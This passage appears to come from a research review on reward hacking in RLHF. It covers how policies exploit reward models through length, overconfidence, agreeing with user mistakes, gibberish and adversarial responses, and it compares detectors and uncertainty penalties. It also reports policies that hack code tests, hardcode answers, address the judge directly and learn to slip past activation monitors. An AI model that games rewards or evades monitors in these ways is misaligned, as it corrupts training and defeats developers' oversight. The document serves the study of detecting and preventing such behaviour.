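A response twice the average length can still be within the range of the labelled data. If labelled responses average 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100 and a roughly normal distribution, a 400-token response is longer than about 98% of them. But a dataset of 92,000 responses would contain about 2,100 longer ones, compared with seven examples of the one-in-12,500 response.

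Lamparth and colleagues report a case where quality fell sharply while the measured features hardly changed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a leading open reward model, with a penalty for length. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They conclude that the penalty redirected optimization from length to confidence.

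The policy may not have been exploiting the reward model here. Hedges and explanations take up tokens, so the length penalty alone might have removed them even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher. Either way, answers of about 170 tokens that are slightly more confident than before are unlikely to trigger an alarm based on length or tone.

An ordinary bias can also lead to a detectable pattern in the policy, even when the favored feature is near the training data. In their work on real-time aligned reward models, Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, which are common in chatbot data. They also compared exploited and normal responses in groups of eight, and found that the policy's internal states were less similar across the two groups than within either one.

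### High scores for meaningless text

At the other extreme, a reward model can give very high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) ran two searches for such text against each of two leading 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The table gives average scores.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
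|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish from the first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish from the second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

Between 93 and 100% of the gibberish responses, depending on the search, scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The Llama-based reward model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, so its accuracy on ordinary comparisons did not prevent it from scoring gibberish highly.

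Random tokens are also far from any training data, but they scored well below GPT-5's answers. Distance alone therefore doesn't produce high scores. The reward models give too high a score to particular kinds of strange text, and finding those kinds took a deliberate search without a KL penalty.

Under an ordinary KL penalty, a policy would be very unlikely to produce this gibberish. The best gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. With τ = 0.1, that advantage multiplies its probability by about 10^114. But even if the starting model had a 50% chance of continuing such a text at each token, which is generous, its chance of writing 2,048 tokens of it would be about 10^−617, so the policy would still almost never produce it. At τ = 0.01, the factor grows to about 10^1142, and gibberish becomes the optimal response. Even then, the policy would have to generate such text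 during training before training could reinforce it.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy against the Llama-based reward model with an ordinary KL penalty and no length penalty. The policy's trivia accuracy stayed at its starting level, which would hardly be possible if the policy had drifted into gibberish.

### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for exploits that are still mostly readable. They trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores as low as possible. Against three large reward models, they found responses that repeated the prompt, contained nonsense in the middle of a long text or had no punctuation.

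They compared this search with ordinary overoptimization, training a policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. The table shows how often human judges rated a response worse than an alternative that the reward model had scored lower.

| Reward model | Deliberate search | Ordinary overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% |
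| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% |

In a simulation with a gold reward model, the researchers counted only responses that the proxy scored above average and the gold model scored near the very bottom. At least 92% of the responses found by search met both conditions, compared with less than 3% of those from ordinary overoptimization. The overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

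This suggests that extreme failures are uncommon unless someone searches for them. Ordinary overoptimization could still be harmful, because the strict standard excludes answers whose scores are only somewhat too high.

Bukharin and colleagues also checked whether disagreement between the two reward models predicted quality. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for the SFT model's responses and −0.70 for the responses found by the search. The search probably created much of the stronger correlation, because it favored responses that scored low on a reward model trained on the gold model's labels. The researchers acknowledge that the method also can't find responses that both reward models overrate.

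They then added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each with an ordinary response preferred to an adversarial one. After two rounds, the search stopped finding adversarial responses. Ordinary reinforcement learning could also run up to three times as long before reward hacking set in, though the best gold score in the simulation hardly improved. This is some evidence that ordinary training eventually reaches weaknesses related to the ones found by searching. But the policy's responses also lengthened less, so the extra comparisons may have made the reward model more robust in general.

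### Which exploits ordinary training finds

The table classifies each kind of exploit by its distance from the preference data and by whether reward models are likely to give it similar scores.

| Exploit | Distance from the data | Scores | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's mistake, or sounding too sure | Near | Confident | Ordinary training |
| Too many lists | Near, for any single response | Mostly confident | Ordinary training |
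| Answers twice the usual length | Near the edge | Confident among similar reward models | Ordinary training |
| Rare bad responses that best-of-n selects | Thinly covered | Probably uncertain | Ordinary selection with a large n |
| Endless repetition or farewells | Far | Probably uncertain | Ordinary training that goes on too long |
| Repeated prompts, missing punctuation, inserted nonsense | Far | Uncertain | Mainly deliberate search |
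| Entirely meaningless text | Far | Unknown | Deliberate search without a KL penalty |

Some of these placements are guesses. The best-of-n row relies on Coste and colleagues' result that penalizing disagreement prevented overoptimization at n = 12,500, which would be surprising if their reward models had agreed about the bad responses. But their false labels were random, and with human labels more of the rare responses might belong in the confident column. For meaningless text, each search used only one reward model's scores, so we don't know whether others would also have scored the text highly. Bukharin and colleagues' readable attacks transferred only weakly or not at all between reward models, which makes disagreement more likely.

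Length exploits are the hardest to place because the same bias can produce them both near the training data and far from it. A reward model that overvalues length may first push a policy's responses from 200 tokens to 400, a length with plenty of training examples, and later to 5,000, a length with none. A distance penalty could stop the policy before its responses reach 5,000 tokens, but it would leave the padding in the 400-token responses.

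## Whether the signal separates exploited responses from merely new ones

Successful training makes even a policy's good answers differ from the SFT model's answers and from anything the annotators compared, and a reward model may be uncertain about them for that reason alone. A penalty on uncertainty or distance would then hold back improvement along with exploitation. To target exploits, the penalty needs a signal that is higher for exploited responses than for good responses that are equally new.

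### Why an average can't settle it

Suppose a reward model's uncertainty is 1 on familiar responses. By step 1,000 the policy has replaced all of these with new ones, half of them sound and half exploited, and average uncertainty has doubled. At least three situations would produce that result:

| What the signal responds to | Sound new responses | Exploited responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
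| Exploitation | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Novelty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Good answers, more than exploits | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A penalty would help in the first situation, treat sound and exploited responses alike in the second, and make exploitation worse in the third. Coste and colleagues recorded growing variance under PPO, which could happen in any of the three.

Looking at individual responses doesn't solve the problem if they come from different points in training. Suppose 10% of 1,000 early responses are exploited and 50% of 1,000 late ones, and every late response has higher uncertainty than every early one, but uncertainty is unrelated to exploitation within each group. If a researcher pools the groups, a random exploited response will be more uncertain than a random sound one 74% of the time (counting ties as half), because most exploited responses came late and most sound ones came early.

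### A matched comparison

A better test compares exploited and sound responses that answer the same prompt, come from the same training step and have about the same reward. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the value is below 0.5, penalizing uncertainty would favor exploits.

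Each kind of matching rules out a different explanation. A reward model may be uncertain about every answer to an obscure question, so the responses should answer the same prompts. The policy's style drifts during training, so they should come from the same training steps. Their rewards should match because exploited responses have high scores by definition, and some uncertainty estimates, such as AdvPO's, tend to rise with the score whether or not it is deserved. Length is also worth matching, since a longer response has more chances to contain something unusual.

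Some studies of agents and language models control for such differences. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, compares hacking and honest runs only within the same agent model, task family, dataset size and prompt condition. The number of experiments an agent marked "keep" separated hacking runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.759. *U-Space* (2026) pairs 100 hacking responses with control responses to the same tasks and measures how well length alone distinguishes them. Neither study measures a reward model's uncertainty.

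A good result for one uncertainty estimate wouldn't show that others work, because *RewardUQ* found that the best-performing method varied from case to case. AUROC measures only how well an estimate ranks responses, but a penalty also has to be the right size. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the tuned weight in UWO may be compensating for variances on the wrong scale. An estimate could therefore rate every exploited response as more uncertain than every sound one and still produce a penalty too small to change which the policy prefers.

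### False alarms when exploits are rare

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses and 5% are exploited, so there are 500 exploits and 9,500 sound responses. A developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of the sound responses, which gives 475 false alarms. If the uncertainty scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal variances, the results are:

| AUROC | Exploits caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are exploits |
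|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 92 | 475 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 283 | 475 | 37% |
| 0.95 | 376 | 475 | 44% |

Even at an AUROC of 0.95, most alarms can be false when exploits are rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a tool-use benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the evaluation 0.6% of the time and a related model trained with reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. With the detector in the last row, about 8% of alarms would be correct at the lower rate and 71% at the higher one.

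The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer uses the signal. In best-of-n sampling, discarding a good response does little harm if several others are almost as good. In reinforcement learning, penalizing a good response trains the policy to avoid whatever made it unusual. Even a 5% false-alarm rate could then do a lot of harm if the wrongly flagged responses include the policy's biggest improvements.

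### Deciding which responses are exploited

The matched comparison also requires labels, and a gold reward model used to supply them may share the proxy's errors, which can make the signal look better than it is. Suppose an ensemble's members disagree more about half of the exploited responses than about any sound one, and their disagreement about the other half has the same distribution as for sound responses. The true AUROC is 0.75. If the gold model also overrates the second half, the researcher will label those responses sound. The exploited group will then contain only the high-disagreement exploits, and the measured AUROC will be 1.

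A language-model judge finds only the faults its guidelines describe, which is the weakness of the GPT-4 labels in the InfoRM studies, and it can miss even those. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with a more reliable test. They put the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID. They count a response as a hack if it is correct with that ID but becomes wrong when the ID contains a wrong answer, and as honest if it is correct with both.

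They used a similar test for code, which put the honest share of one group of responses at 55 to 59%. The judge (GPT-5.3) rated 94 to 100% of the responses it read from that group as honest. It read only the 16 responses closest to the group's center, which may have been clearer cases than the rest, but the researchers also conclude that the judge tends to overestimate honesty.

Exact checks of this kind exist for only some tasks. A developer can run a program against tests, but has no comparable way to verify that a summary is useful. Even where a check exists, it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones if they all fail. This happened in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* when Afrin and Shihab tried to use a set of programming problems and their language model solved none of them.

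### A comparison inside a reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the matched comparison in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train a policy, the Hacker, to find responses that a frozen reward model overrates, while training a small classifier, the Auditor, to recognize those responses from the reward model's internal representation. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so both improve.

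The researchers then took 500 genuine and 500 exploited responses, all with rewards above 0.85, and compared their average scores.

| Score | Genuine | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4's assessment of the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor's probability that the response is genuine | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82 across three kinds of exploit: agreeing with the user's mistakes, excessive length, and code that games its tests. This suggests that a reward model can represent a difference between good and exploited responses that its score doesn't reflect. It also suggests that some exploits near the preference data, such as agreeing with a mistake, are detectable in principle.

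The Auditor learns from examples of exploits rather than estimating uncertainty, and what it learns is partly specific to those exploits. Auditors trained on agreement detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming reached only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues also tried a simpler geometric score, which measures whether a response differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. Its AUROC was 0.64. If exploits had one common signature in the reward model, we would expect better results from both tests.

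The comparison also confounds exploitation with newness, because the genuine responses were preferred answers from the preference data, while the Auditor's training examples of exploits came from the Hacker. The Auditor could therefore have done well by recognizing the Hacker's style. A fair test would also include genuine responses from the Hacker.

The training results are some evidence that the Auditor does more than flag new responses. When the researchers used it to scale down suspicious rewards for Llama 3.1 8B, the model's rate of agreeing with mistakes fell from 67.6% to 36.4%, while its helpfulness score fell only from 79.2 to 78.6. A KL penalty reduced the rate only to 53.8% and lowered helpfulness to 70.1. An Auditor that discouraged everything new would probably have lowered helpfulness by more than 0.6 points.

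### Hacks in code and mathematics

Most of the 2026 work with more reliable labels concerns code and mathematics. Its detectors use the policy's internal states or output, and a test suite often takes the place of the reward model. These studies can therefore show whether hacks differ detectably from honest work, but not whether exploited responses look unfamiliar to a reward model.

Wang and colleagues' method, called GRIFT, represents a response by how the policy's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. It works in four steps:

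1. Compute the gradient of the response's probability with respect to small adapters in five of the policy's layers.
2. Compress the gradient into a list of 1,024 numbers, the response's "fingerprint".
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters, and have a judge read 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks.
4. Score every response by its relative distance from the two cluster centers.

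The table compares the F1 scores of GRIFT and other detectors on mathematics. F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Clusters of internal states | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
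| Linear classifier on internal states | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The hacks were hard to tell from honest solutions on the surface. They averaged 299 words at step 5, against 288 for honest solutions, and were slightly shorter than honest solutions at step 10. A hack can look ordinary as text and still differ in how the policy processes it.

Wang and colleagues take the last row as evidence that a linear classifier can't detect these hacks, which seems too strong. The boundary between two clusters of this kind is linear, so a linear classifier with enough labelled examples should do at least roughly as well as clustering the same internal states. The classifier's poor score may reflect how they trained it more than what the states contain.

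By step 20, about 92% of the correct-looking responses were hacks, and all three clustering methods failed because they tend to divide responses into groups of similar size. A detector that looks for unusual responses within the policy's current output has a similar weakness, because a hack is no longer unusual once the policy uses it most of the time. Measuring distance from a fixed reference set, as InfoRM does, avoids this problem.

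Other methods track the policy's internal states token by token. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that signs of hacking often appear in these states before they appear in the final output, although the timing differs between models. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a monitor before the policy had learned to hack. They had another language model write examples of hacking and honest coding, ran these through the original policy, and trained the monitor on the resulting internal states. After reinforcement learning taught the policy to cheat its tests, the unchanged monitor distinguished hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995.

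That figure leaves out ambiguous passages, such as those in which the policy only considers a hack. Still, among 553 responses, the monitor flagged every hacked one, with 14 false alarms. Ten of the 14 contained exploit-related reasoning that the labelling rules missed because they applied only to the final answer. The monitor didn't need examples of this policy hacking. Unlike an outlier test, though, it required the researchers to know which exploits to expect.

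Detection can also take very little compute. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a network of 14 million parameters on records of agents working in a computer terminal. It caught 83% of hacks with a 5% false-alarm rate, and its AUROC was 0.947. But when they removed the agents' written reasoning, the AUROC fell to 0.62. A second network, trained without that reasoning, reached an AUROC of 0.76 and caught only 23% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate.

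The difference may partly come from how the records were prepared. The exploited records came from agents prompted to hack, and a language model then rewrote the agents' messages to remove mentions of hacking. The honest records were not rewritten, so a detector could score well by recognizing the rewriter's style. As with the Auditor, the two groups differ in more than whether they contain exploits.

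*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison and combines hacking-related examples from eleven public datasets. Six language models with no special training judged 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. The best AUROC was 0.962, and false-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% to 35.3%. The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns. Quan and colleagues warn that a detector can raise its pooled AUROC by separating easy hacks in one dataset from easy honest responses in another, so they also average the results within each dataset. This lowers the best model's score only slightly, to 0.943.

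These judges see the task as well as the response, and the hack can often be inferred from the task. In one example, a recommendation letter is graded partly on how often it uses positive words, and the hack is to fill it with superlatives. Someone who knows the grading rule can spot this easily, but a reward model that has learned to give superlatives high scores has no such description of its own error.

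*U-Space* offers a more direct hint that language models represent some hacks as strange. For each of three models, the paper looked for the words that best matched the difference between the model's internal representations of hacking and control responses. Those words included "ironic" and "bizarre" for one model and "joke" and "fake" for another. However, at least one of the hacks contained a sentence addressed to the judge, which would stand out in almost any answer.

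### What a penalty does to its own signal

A signal that passes the matched comparison before training may still fail once a developer penalizes it. Suppose a starting model's answers are 98% sound. Another 1% are exploits that the signal flags, and 1% are exploits that it misses. The reward model scores both kinds of exploit 0.5 points above the sound answers, and the KL coefficient τ is 0.1. The optimal policies under the usual objective are:

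| Policy | Sound | Flagged exploits | Missed exploits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.75 |
| Trained without a penalty | 24.8% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 0.75 |
| Trained with a 0.5-point penalty on flagged responses | 39.6% | 0.4% | 60.0% | 0.50 |

The penalty reduces exploits from about 75% of answers to 60%. But the signal misses nearly all of the remaining exploits, so it is now almost useless for detection, even though the uncertainty estimate itself hasn't changed. Average uncertainty would also be close to its starting level, which a developer could easily mistake for success.

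Afrin and Shihab's bounds on overstatement have the same problem. They apply to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the evaluators' errors remain calibrated given the search's history.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide the most relevant measurements. They repeated the reinforcement learning that had produced hacking, this time with the frozen monitor guiding it, and ran it for 720 steps with three random seeds. They tried two methods:

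- **Changing the reward.** Each flagged token cost 4 points, and heavily flagged responses lost the reward for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero with all three seeds. When the researchers passed the original 553 responses through the trained policies, the monitor still flagged nearly all the hacks.
- **Penalizing the monitor's score in the training loss.** Here training could adjust the policy's weights to lower the score directly. Hacking stayed low for roughly 300 steps but eventually returned with all three seeds. By step 720, the monitor raised no alarms on the original hacks.

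In the second case the monitor could still rank tokens, with a token-level AUROC above 0.99, but its scores had fallen below the alarm threshold. A new threshold might fix this, though the researchers didn't test whether it would restore control of training. The result is hard to reconcile with the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which calls the monitoring of internal states an "unmaskable" signal.

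The first method is more like an uncertainty penalty on a reward model. A frozen reward model always represents a given text the same way, so the policy can avoid the penalty only by writing something else. Testing the monitor on old responses can't reveal this kind of evasion, because their text doesn't change. The better evidence is that hacking stayed near zero when measured by fixed rules independent of the monitor.

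But those rules cover only known exploits, and the policy might find others. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the monitor to steer the policy's internal states while it wrote. This eliminated tampering with the tests, which the monitor had learned to recognize. The monitor had not learned to recognize hardcoded answers, and one answer still passed by returning prepared strings in the order of the tests, whatever the input.

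Nobody appears to have made comparable measurements for uncertainty in reward models. Experiments with UWO, AdvPO and the distance penalty of Miao and colleagues show that average uncertainty or the number of outliers stays lower under a penalty. That would happen if the policy stopped producing exploits, but also if it switched to exploits that the penalty doesn't detect. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to repeat the matched comparison at several points during penalized training, using labels that don't depend on the reward model.
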